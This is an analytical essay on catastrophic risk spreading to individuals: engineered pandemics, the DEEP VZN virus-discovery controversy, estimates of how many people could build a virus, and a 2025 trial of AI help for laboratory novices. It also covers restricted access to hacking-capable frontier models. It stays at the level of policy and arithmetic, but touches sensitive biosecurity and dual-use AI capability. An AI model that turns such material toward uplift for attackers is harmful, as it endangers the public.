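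Reid thinks it will. In 1952, he said, playing draughts against a computer took exceptional talent and one of the 19 existing copies of a particular machine. Today, anybody with a phone can do it. He expects biology to change in the same way because a genome is a small data file, which anyone can copy once an expert has created it. In a short essay published with the video of his talk, Reid (2019) imagined a virologist in 2026 who designs a terrible virus to try to understand pandemics. In the talk, hackers steal the file from her university. At first only a genius could turn it into a living virus, but 15 years later a high school's DNA printer might be enough.

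The talk's chart showed the falling price of genetic sequencing, or reading DNA. Reid granted that reading, editing and making DNA are different disciplines, but said all were advancing very quickly. Cheap reading is weak evidence that making a working virus will become cheap. Computers also spread because companies could sell billions of them, whereas there is no mass market for a machine that makes pandemic viruses. The more realistic worry is that somebody will misuse a general-purpose DNA printer that companies sell for legitimate uses. A government could require such printers to refuse dangerous sequences, but it could hardly have imposed a similar requirement on every computer program.

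Reid admitted that the few people who might have been able to make a doomsday virus in 2019 tended to be stable and successful. He was more worried about a time when thousands of graduate students, and later every stressed medical student, could make one. He pointed out that the man who murdered 12 people at a Batman premiere had been a doctoral student in neuroscience. That example shows that advanced training doesn't rule out mass murder, but it is little evidence of how often people with such training commit it.

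The word "apocalypse" here covers a wide range of disasters, including some that would be global catastrophes but not existential ones. For example, Reid calculated that an attack that killed only 0.1% of humanity would kill about eight million people, and said that civilisation would survive but be "permanently disfigured". The World Health Organization's estimate of deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 alone is nearly twice that, and civilisation has largely recovered.

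In 2021 Reid described something much worse, a virus that kills half the people it infects. He didn't assume that everyone would catch it. In his scenario, workers at a power station see colleagues dying and stay at home to protect their families. Without electricity, the internet fails, and soon food supplies and policing do too. A disease could plausibly do damage this way beyond the deaths it causes directly, but nobody knows whether the collapse would be permanent. Survivors would have strong reasons to restart the power station, and many of them would be immune.

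### A global immune system

Reid doesn't want to ban synthetic biology. He expects it to cure cancer and repair the environment, and he thinks a ban would leave the field to people who ignore the law, because biologists, unlike bomb-makers, can work out of sight. He would rather train more bioengineers, and said in the TED talk that at least a million out of every million and one will be on humanity's side.

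This advice is in tension with his own argument, since every new bioengineer is another person who might be able to build a virus. Reid answers that the defenders have a head start. In 2019 he thought the real dangers were at least a decade away, so a million allies would have time to prepare before the first attacker was ready. This answer works only if those allies spend the time on defence and if good defences are possible, since even a large majority is little help against one person whose weapon nobody can stop.

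He called the defences he wanted a "global immune system", layered like the human one. The 2019 version included pathogen sensors as common as smoke detectors, printers that would make vaccines in local pharmacies, and better treatment for the depression and trauma that can precede a massacre. According to Summify's *Engineering the Apocalypse*, a machine-written summary of the 2021 episode, he later divided the system into five parts and put its cost in the low billions of dollars a year.

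| Part of the system | Example | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Safer DNA synthesis | Screening orders for dangerous sequences | Public good, close to weakest-link |
| Early detection | A constant watch for new pathogens | Public good if the warnings are open to all |
| Hardening of everyday life | Ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air | Club good for people in the building, with some benefit to everyone they meet |
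| Drugs and vaccines against whole families of viruses | A universal flu vaccine | Public good if the recipe is open; each dose is private |
| Emergency response | Stockpiles of masks and ventilators | Mostly private goods that governments buy in advance |

Most of the system therefore consists of public goods or private goods that help supply them. A mask protects its wearer first, but each infection it prevents also protects people who never bought one. Reid describes the danger in terms of private power, but his remedy depends on shared spending, which countries and citizens tend to leave to one another.

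He gave recent evidence of this in the 2021 episode, citing figures from *The Economist* that showed civilian biosecurity funding had fallen by 27% between 2015 and 2019. He added that governments had broken contracts with vaccine makers once the swine flu pandemic faded, costing the companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet in 2019 he had proposed that bioengineers spend a fifth of their working time building defences "for the common good". An employer that agreed would lose a fifth of its engineers' work and share the benefit with every competitor, so few would agree without a subsidy or a law.

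DNA screening shows why voluntary measures aren't enough. Companies in an industry consortium screen their orders, and they have about 80% of the world's gene-making capacity, according to an estimate in Summify's summary. If the companies with the other 20% sell to anybody, an attacker will go to them. Reid wanted mandatory rules, coordinated between countries, that also covered benchtop DNA printers in laboratories.

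Reid may also profit from some of these defences. He and Chris Anderson of TED run Resilience Reserve, a venture fund that backs companies meant to make the world more resilient. In 2019 he argued that "experts with upside" shouldn't have a monopoly on governing dangerous technology, and the same caution applies to investors. His financial interest is no reason to doubt that screening and disease surveillance are worth buying, and people with no stake in his fund also believe they are.

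### DEEP VZN

In 2021 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which then distributed most American foreign aid, announced a five-year, $125 million programme called DEEP VZN, pronounced "deep vision". It aimed to discover dangerous animal viruses before they reached people. An earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, had found about 1,200 new viruses in ten years, and the agency hoped DEEP VZN would find about 10,000.

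Reid heard about it while talking to officials in Washington about biosecurity. He then interviewed Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT, and released the conversation on his own podcast and on Harris's *Making Sense*, where it appeared as *Recipes for Future Plagues* (2022). By their account, the programme had three stages. Teams would collect viruses in about a dozen countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, from places such as bat caves and wild meat markets. Laboratories would test the viruses to estimate which could start a pandemic. USAID would then publish the genomes and a list ranking the viruses by danger.

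Reid objected to every stage. He argued that a virus in a remote cave threatens fewer people than the same virus in a city laboratory, because laboratories of every safety level have leaked. Testing would add to the danger by drawing attention to the most dangerous viruses, which dozens of other laboratories might then want to study. He feared publication most. Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people could already build a virus from its genome, so publishing the genome of a pandemic virus would enable all of them, unvetted, to build it.

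The genomes would have been a public good, like anything on the open internet, and USAID meant them to help provide a second public good, protection from pandemics. Reid and Esvelt objected that thousands of individuals could use the same free files to gain a power that only governments, or nobody, should have.

Supporters of virus discovery could reply that health officials protect people better when they know what to look for. If officials knew which bats carried a dangerous virus, they could watch nearby villages and start work on a vaccine. The programme would also train scientists in countries where new diseases often appear. Reid put the best arguments he could find for DEEP VZN to Esvelt in the second half of the interview. On the page for After On's *Recipes for Future Plagues*, he wrote that some very smart and ethical people sincerely believed in the programme. Openness has also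 served science well, as Esvelt accepts. "Almost all the time, it is better for us to know," he told 80,000 Hours in a later interview.

He thought this case was an exception because the benefits were small. Health workers don't need a ranked list of viruses to monitor people who handle wild animals, and he wanted USAID to spend more on that part of the programme. The list wouldn't speed up vaccines much either. By 2022 scientists could design an mRNA vaccine in about a day, and testing and regulation took up most of the roughly 340 days between the publication of the COVID-19 genome and the approval of a vaccine. Nobody can find out whether a vaccine prevents a disease that no one has caught without infecting volunteers with it.

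This last argument is a little too strong, because researchers can test a vaccine's safety and dose before any outbreak, which would save some of the 340 days. Esvelt replied that one trial vaccine for each virus family would provide most of this information, without anyone having to find and publish the worst member of the family.

Another reply to Esvelt is that the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the 1918 flu are already online, so a few more would make little difference. Esvelt thought these viruses were less dangerous than they sounded, because the world has vaccines or partial immunity against some of them and others spread slowly enough to control. A new pandemic virus might spread too fast to control, with no vaccine or existing immunity against it.

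Much also depends on whether laboratory tests can really pick out a pandemic virus. If they can't, the list would be of little use to either health officials or attackers. But an attacker could put up with a lot of error. If five viruses on the list each had an even chance of causing a pandemic, the chance that at least one of them would is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

Some rough arithmetic helps to compare the two risks. Esvelt counted about four natural pandemics a century, or one every 25 years. Reid's 1,000 suicidal mass murderers a year, in a world of 7.5 billion people, come to one person in 7.5 million. Suppose that the 30,000 skilled people were just as likely as anyone else to become mass murderers, and that each one who did would succeed in starting a pandemic. The expected number of attacks each year would be

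$$30{,}000 \times \frac{1}{7{,}500{,}000} = 0.004$$

That is one attack every 250 years. If each were as bad as a single natural pandemic, DEEP VZN would do more good than harm as long as it prevented more than a tenth of natural pandemics. That is more favourable to the programme than Reid's warnings suggest. But an attacker with a list could release several viruses at once. If each attack released eight, the programme would have to prevent four-fifths of natural pandemics to break even. If the number of skilled people grew tenfold, even single-virus attacks would cancel out the benefit of preventing every natural pandemic. Since nobody can withdraw a genome from the internet, the larger number of people who would later have the skills matters more than the 30,000.

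The calculation understates the risk of publication by leaving out laboratory accidents, hostile governments and organised groups, and overstates it by assuming that every attack would work. Nobody knows which error is larger. Still, even someone who thinks attackers are very rare has a reason to hold back the genomes if the skill is spreading fast and the benefit of publishing is small.

As a middle course, USAID could have shared the genomes only with laboratories it trusted, which would have made the genomes a club good. The same idea had come up in the dispute over H5N1, but nobody could find a workable way to do it. Genomes shared with laboratories in a dozen countries also may not stay secret for long.

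Reid described on Making Sense in 2026 how the programme ended. He and Harris had especially hoped their episode would reach Samantha Power, the head of USAID, but Russia invaded Ukraine a few days before it came out, and for a couple of months nothing happened. Then a loose alliance formed, with help from Chelsea Clinton and from Helena, an organisation that brings experts together to work on global problems. The Republican senators Lindsey Graham and James Risch had already written to USAID with concerns of their own, and Esvelt testified at a Senate hearing in the summer of 2022. Reid's group soon heard that the dangerous work would never go ahead, and USAID formally ended the programme in September 2023.

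Reid took part in the campaign, so his account naturally makes it look important. The senators' letters show that he wasn't the first to raise the alarm. An agency can also drop a programme for several reasons at once.

### Is "privatising" the right word?

"Diffusion" is a more accurate name than "privatisation" for the spread of the power to cause a catastrophe. A government that privatises a railway gives up something it owns, but the nuclear states have kept their arsenals while other people have been acquiring a different means of mass killing. The number of people with the capability grows without anyone having to hand anything over. The distinction affects what can be done about the spread, because a government can reverse a privatisation by buying the railway back, which it can't do with a genome that thousands of people have copied.

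The word "privatising" best fits the people Reid first applied it to. A virologist who makes a more dangerous flu virus may gain a famous paper while everyone else shares the risk. This closely resembles the behaviour of the bankers Reid criticised in his TED talk, who kept the gains and left the losses to the public. Even here, "private" describes only who made the decision, because the American government helped pay for both H5N1 projects and could have refused. The Cold War was also less public than Reid made it sound. Soviet citizens couldn't vote Leonid Brezhnev out of office, and people in Brazil or India had no say in the risks either side took.

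The word fits a lone killer less well, because such a person aims to cause harm, not to profit while others bear the risk. It fits DEEP VZN worst, although Reid and Harris discussed the programme at length under that title. Officials designed it, taxpayers paid for it, and Reid doubted that even ten organisations in the world could have carried out such a plan in 2021. He was confident that its designers included no terrorists or mass murderers. A government was about to give dangerous knowledge to everybody for free, so private people would have gained power through a public decision.

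Using one word for all these cases also hides how much their remedies differ. In a June 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *The Existential Threat of Engineered Viruses and Lab Leaks*, Reid himself distinguished malicious attackers from researchers who create dangerous pathogens in universities, government or industry. He considered the researchers the easier problem, because governments could agree that no line of research justifies making a virus that might wipe out humanity if it escaped. Every country would have to join, but the researchers mostly want to obey the law and keep their funding. Companies that sell DNA will usually comply with a legal duty to screen their customers, especially if their competitors face the same duty.

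Losing a grant or paying a fine would not deter somebody who expects to die in the attack. To protect itself from that person, society has to keep the means out of reach, notice the plan early, or have defences ready when the virus appears. Returning the dangerous capability to state control, the simpler answer that the word "privatising" suggests, might have restrained the virologists but would have done nothing about DEEP VZN, which the state already controlled.

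## How many people could cause a catastrophe, and how many would

Reid's warning depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each of them is to do it. Suppose that *n* people have the ability, and that each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that somebody does so that year is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that none of them does. Over *t* years, the exponent becomes *nt*.

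Kevin Esvelt estimates that 30,000 people could build a virus from its genome. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in any year and every attack succeeds, the risk is about 3% a year and 59% over 30 years. If only one attack in a hundred succeeds, the risk is about 0.03% a year and 0.9% over 30 years. The table also shows the results for a rate of one person in 7.5 million, which follows from Reid's count of suicidal mass murderers.

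| Yearly chance that a capable person attacks | Attacks that succeed | Risk per year | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | All | 3% | 59% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 7.5 million | All | 0.4% | 11% |
| 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.12% |

So two people who agree on the 30,000 can still disagree about the risk by a factor of several hundred.

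When the yearly risk of a catastrophe is small, it is close to the number of people who could cause one (*n*) times the chance that each of them does so that year (*p*), so halving either number halves the risk. Esvelt (2022) claims in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that secure screening of every synthetic DNA order could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If he is right, screening would lower the risk as much as making 99 attacks in 100 fail.

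### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula treats the 30,000 people as independent, but people copy each other and work in groups. If they belonged to 300 teams of 100 that only acted together, and each team had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the yearly risk would be 0.03% instead of 3%. On the other hand, a team may succeed where its members would have failed alone. A famous attack could also inspire imitators. For the same average number of attacks, fewer years would then have any attack, but the bad years would be much worse.

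The formula also keeps *n*, the number of capable people, constant. If *n* grew by 10% a year, the 30-year risk would rise from 0.9% to about 5%. It could also jump. In December 2021, Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the number of actors with a credible pandemic weapon was zero, "as far as we know". Many people could assemble a virus, but nobody had identified one likely to cause a new pandemic. He thought small malevolent groups probably couldn't find one, since leading scientists had spent well over $100 million looking without success. If somebody published a convincing candidate, as he feared DEEP VZN would, *n* would go from zero to thousands almost at once.

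The last assumption is that willingness is unrelated to skill. A virologist has spent years training for a career and has a lot to lose, which suggests a lower *p*. But someone who wants to kill on that scale might study virology for that purpose. Esvelt thinks a modern equivalent of the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor who killed people with homemade bombs, would probably study virology for this reason. A few such people could add more to the risk than all other virologists combined.

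### How long a civilisation would last

The physician John Sotos used the same formula to ask how long a technological civilisation can survive. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), he called the number of capable actors *E* and each one's yearly probability of ending civilisation *P*. There is an even chance that civilisation will have ended after about

$$\frac{0.7}{E \times P}$$

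years. With 30,000 actors and a probability of one in a million, that is 23 years. If only one attack in a hundred succeeds, it is about 2,300.

Sotos estimated that *E* is about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. These papers had about 1.56 million authors, of whom about 180,000 had written five or more. He acknowledged that far fewer people engineer organisms, so his count is better evidence of how many people could learn the skill than of how many have it.

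In one of Sotos's milder examples, 10,000 actors each have a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation. Civilisation then has an even chance of lasting 700 years, but a 1% chance of ending within the first ten. Sotos pointed out that ten years is a short time to develop a defence, when the common cold still has no vaccine.

He also thought the model might explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In the model, half of civilisations survive one median lifetime and a quarter survive two. Only about one in $10^{24}$ survives 80 median lifetimes, and the visible universe has roughly $10^{24}$ stars.

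If the median civilisation lasts 700 years, it takes 56,000 years for the share that survive to fall to one in $10^{24}$, and *E* and *P* must never fall during that time. Sotos suggested that each new defence might be followed by a new kind of attack. But if one civilisation in a million found a lasting defence, one in a million would survive.

He also argued that letting *P* vary around its average would only make survival less likely. That is true when the probability differs between people. If one of the 30,000 is certain to act and the rest never would, the average probability is one in 30,000. The formula then gives a yearly risk of 63%, but the real risk is 100%. Uncertainty about a probability that everyone shares has the opposite effect. If *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, it averages one in a million, yet the 30-year risk is 42% instead of 59%. Since nobody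 knows *p*, long forecasts from a single best guess tend to overstate the risk.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could try to keep this secret, but other physicists would work it out and some would talk. Governments could not confiscate all the glass and batteries either, so people would eventually start destroying cities.

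Bostrom argued that in any large population, a tiny fraction of people would use a weapon of mass destruction out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He called the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive each one has to be to end civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thought civilisation would probably end within a few years.

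Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. This would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

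He considered four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He saw only limited promise in two of them, restricting technology and ensuring that nobody wants to destroy the world. The other two were policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group, and global governance strong enough to make countries cooperate. He thought a general solution to dangers like "easy nukes" would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". For biology, he also suggested milder measures, such as background checks for some laboratory staff and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

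Bostrom's argument for the residual is persuasive if everyone has the weapon. If one person in a million would use it each year, 8 billion people would include 8,000 attackers a year. But at the same rate, a group of 30,000 specialists would produce one attacker about every 33 years, and if the true rate is one in a billion, one about every 33,000 years. The argument shows that some people would use such a weapon, but it doesn't show that any of them have the necessary skill.

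False alarms are a serious problem for surveillance. Suppose a system wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each year. Watching the whole world would produce 8 million false alarms a year. Watching only the 30,000 specialists would produce 30, which investigators could handle. But if there is one attacker every 33 years, they would still clear about 1,000 innocent people for each real attacker. This favours Bostrom's milder measures.

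Worldwide surveillance could also help a dictator stay in power forever, which Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects. And it would give more power to governments, which ran Biopreparat and planned DEEP VZN. A person could accept his hypothesis and still think universal surveillance is more dangerous than an unprotected world, at least until there is better evidence that such a technology exists.

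The need for surveillance also depends on how good other defences can become. Bostrom accepted that a vulnerability closes once protection is affordable. There may never be a way to protect a city from a nuclear bomb. But a virus has to spread from person to person, and comfortable respirators and germ-killing lamps could prevent many infections. Esvelt wants to restrict dangerous information mainly to gain time to build these defences.

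### Harm by people who mean well

People could cause a catastrophe without wanting one. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some action alone. If each relies on personal judgement, somebody will act more often than is best, because only the most optimistic member has to favour acting.

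Suppose that ten laboratories each have the genome of a dangerous virus, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one publishes is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

With 30 laboratories, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 96%. This is the many-actors formula applied to honest mistakes instead of malice, and sensible people make mistakes far more often than one time in a million. Restraint here is a weakest-link good, since nine careful laboratories can't make up for a mistake by the tenth.

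*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) started from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. Examples of the unilateralist's curse given on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, include leaks about weapons technology and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The dispute over the 1918 flu virus was nearly another, since the editor of *Science* was prepared to publish against the advisory board's advice.

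To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. A vote is one way to apply it. If publication required a majority vote of the ten laboratories, six would have to make the same mistake, which has about a one in 7,000 chance of happening. Requiring unanimous consent would be too strict, since it would block 65% of good publications if each laboratory had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting.

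*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conceded that the historical record does not support their principle. Majorities have often been wrong, and many reforms and discoveries began with someone who ignored them. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything. The objection is less persuasive when a mistake could kill millions and could not be reversed, because the world could not learn from it and try again.

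Voting also works only if the laboratories make different mistakes. According to Esvelt, for over a dozen years nobody at the agency behind virus discovery seems to have recognised the security risk, and neither did national security experts. If all ten laboratories had missed the risk too, they would have voted to publish.

### Where the 30,000 comes from

Esvelt reached the figure by multiplying a few rough numbers. In his congressional testimony eleven months earlier, he had used different numbers and reached a much lower total.

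| | December 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 million doctorates in the life sciences and related fields worldwide over 30 years | 2,500 American doctorates in virology over 20 years |
| Adjustments | One in 20 has relevant laboratory training, and one in 20 of those is skilled enough | Add three times as many people from related fields, then triple the total because the United States trains about a third of such scientists |
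| Result | 5,000 | 30,000 |

The total grew sixfold because Esvelt changed his method, not because there were 25,000 more virologists. The earlier estimate is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If one person in ten passed each test instead of one in 20, it would be 20,000. Esvelt was careful to call the first figure "over" 5,000 and the second "perhaps" 30,000, but in his interview in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the second had become "at least 30,000 people".

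Both estimates leave out technicians and students, who Esvelt thought might be as numerous as the people with doctorates. But they also count everyone who could follow the most straightforward instructions, which is only part of what an attack would take. Thousands of people probably have the skill. Whether there are 5,000 or 30,000 matters less than *p*, which can't be estimated from the number of people with the skill.

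Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, tried to estimate both numbers. He divided people by their training and gave each group its own rates:

| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Yearly chance of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 0.3 in a million |
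| Bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 0.03 in a million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 0.01 in a million |

The top row gives 30,000 capable people, the same as Esvelt's estimate. After allowing for people the authorities would catch or stop, Righetti estimated the total across all three groups at about 89,000, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000. He assumed the most skilled group was also the most likely to try, perhaps because people seldom attempt what they know they can't do.

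Righetti then assumed that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. He estimated a 0.15% chance each year that a lone attacker or very small group would start an epidemic, with a range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The central estimate comes to about 4% over 30 years. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report, and their median estimate was 0.1% a year. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because they were judging the same model on the same thin evidence.

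The epidemics in this estimate are also much smaller than the disasters Bostrom had in mind. Righetti's central figure is 2.5 million deaths, fewer than COVID-19 caused. It would take about 480 epidemics of that size to kill 15% of humanity. His numbers support spending a lot more on biosecurity, but they aren't evidence that one person could soon end civilisation.

### Why past attacks killed so few

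Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, laboratories and a leader who predicted the end of the world. Seiichi Endo, a member with graduate training in virology, started its biological weapons programme in 1990. Over the next few years, the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax. As far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody, partly because the anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. In 1995, however, cult members killed more than a dozen people by releasing sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway.

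Aum is evidence for both sides. It wanted to kill on a huge scale and still attracted scientists, so some people have both the skill and the willingness. It also failed for years despite having ample money and an expert. Esvelt argues that somebody with Endo's education and resources could do far more today, because making a virus no longer requires a sample of it. But a sample would not have fixed all of Aum's failures.

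The wider record looks similar. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh cites a study that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak alone killed more than seven times as many.

Leigh concludes that a lack of capability is what has held attackers back, but this is only part of the explanation. There were fewer than one of these attacks a year worldwide, so a lack of willing people must have helped too, and many of the attackers weren't trying to kill millions. In the attack that injured the most people, followers of the guru Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 by contaminating salad bars with salmonella to keep voters away from a local election.

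None of the 33 attacks started an epidemic. If each had a 9% chance of starting one, the chance that none would was less than 5%, so the true chance per attack was probably lower than 9%. But this is weak evidence about a future attack with a contagious virus, because anthrax, the agent attackers used most often, does not normally spread from person to person.

### Know-how that is hard to write down

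Scientists often attribute such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a task and find hard to put into words. A microbiologist may see at a glance that a culture is unhealthy without being able to say exactly how. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of biological weapons programmes, has argued that tacit knowledge spreads slowly even between well-funded state teams with full written instructions. If she is right, far more people can read a protocol than can carry it out successfully.

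Esvelt replies that scientists now write detailed protocols so that others won't need tacit knowledge. He reports that a typical advance in biotechnology takes about a year to reach other advanced laboratories, five to reach undergraduates and 12 or 13 to reach high schools. But those students get help from teachers, suppliers and colleagues, and an attacker working in secret has to do without most of it.

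A chatbot could replace some of the missing help, because it can answer questions at any hour and look at photographs of a failed experiment. Righetti estimated what would happen if AI systems enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. With no new safeguards, the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to about 981,000, and the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, or 26% over 30 years.

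### A trial with laboratory novices

An experiment can test whether AI systems give novices that much help. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Righetti was one of the senior authors. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models in the trial ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

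For eight weeks, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, so they recruited too few people to detect a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting that.

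Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the tasks, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the stage. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

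AI was least useful for tasks that were very sensitive to small errors. It often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices couldn't tell they were wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

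The trial also weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge for protection. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells with no teacher, though the researchers had expected this to be hard. Five of them completed all the core tasks in about 150 hours of laboratory time. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately, whereas real attackers would have to find their own and combine the tasks into one project, though they might have years to do it instead of weeks.

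A bigger limitation is that the participants began with the models available in June 2025, and companies have released several new generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Righetti notes that OpenAI had already said in 2025 that models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Companies base such warnings largely on written tests, in which AI models have outperformed experts, and the trial showed how poorly those tests can predict what a novice achieves in a laboratory. The trial can't show whether newer models have closed that gap. Unless novices succeed more often in the next trial, it would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

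## Frontier AI in company hands: what private control protects and what it exposes

Some AI models give the company that controls them both a means of attack and a means of protection, whereas a laboratory that holds a dangerous virus doesn't necessarily have the vaccine. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software shows an attacker a way in and gives the software's owner a list of things to repair.

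In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each decided to withhold models skilled at hacking from the general public. Hacking is unlikely to end humanity, though an attack on power grids or banks could cause global harm. These restrictions are still a useful test of private control, because both companies have published their rules on who may use the models and why. Anthropic now restricts its strongest model for biology in a similar way.

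### The case for restricted access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw went undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

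Restricted access means releasing a powerful model, or its riskiest functions, only to users the developer has chosen. It denies attackers a tool and lets the people who maintain important software use the model to repair flaws before attackers get one that is just as good. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls this head start "a window of time". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes much the same case for Daybreak, the company's programme for defenders.

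Releasing the model to everyone on the same day would be fairer, but it would probably favour attackers at first. Attackers need only one flaw they can exploit, while defenders have to find all of them, write the repairs and get people to install them.

### Who got access

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use its advanced cyber functions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and over 40 other organisations |
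| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Existing members; the public got Fable 5, which blocks high-risk requests |
| 12 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Customers lost access on the orders of the US government |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announced that a small group of testers would go first |
| 6 October | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved applicants, at one of three levels |
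| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers of OpenAI |

Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The June group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the October rules, which have three levels of access. Individuals can apply for the lowest, which covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. The middle level is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, with up to 75 users each. The highest covers tests on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications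 together with the US government. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research. In one of OpenAI's own tests of requests for advanced and risky work, the specially trained model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% for Blue members, barely more than the 1.5% it completed for everybody else.

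Astra went through a similar process. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers included the US government and that OpenAI declined to name the other organisations. GPT-6 Cyber, described in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), has the same rating.

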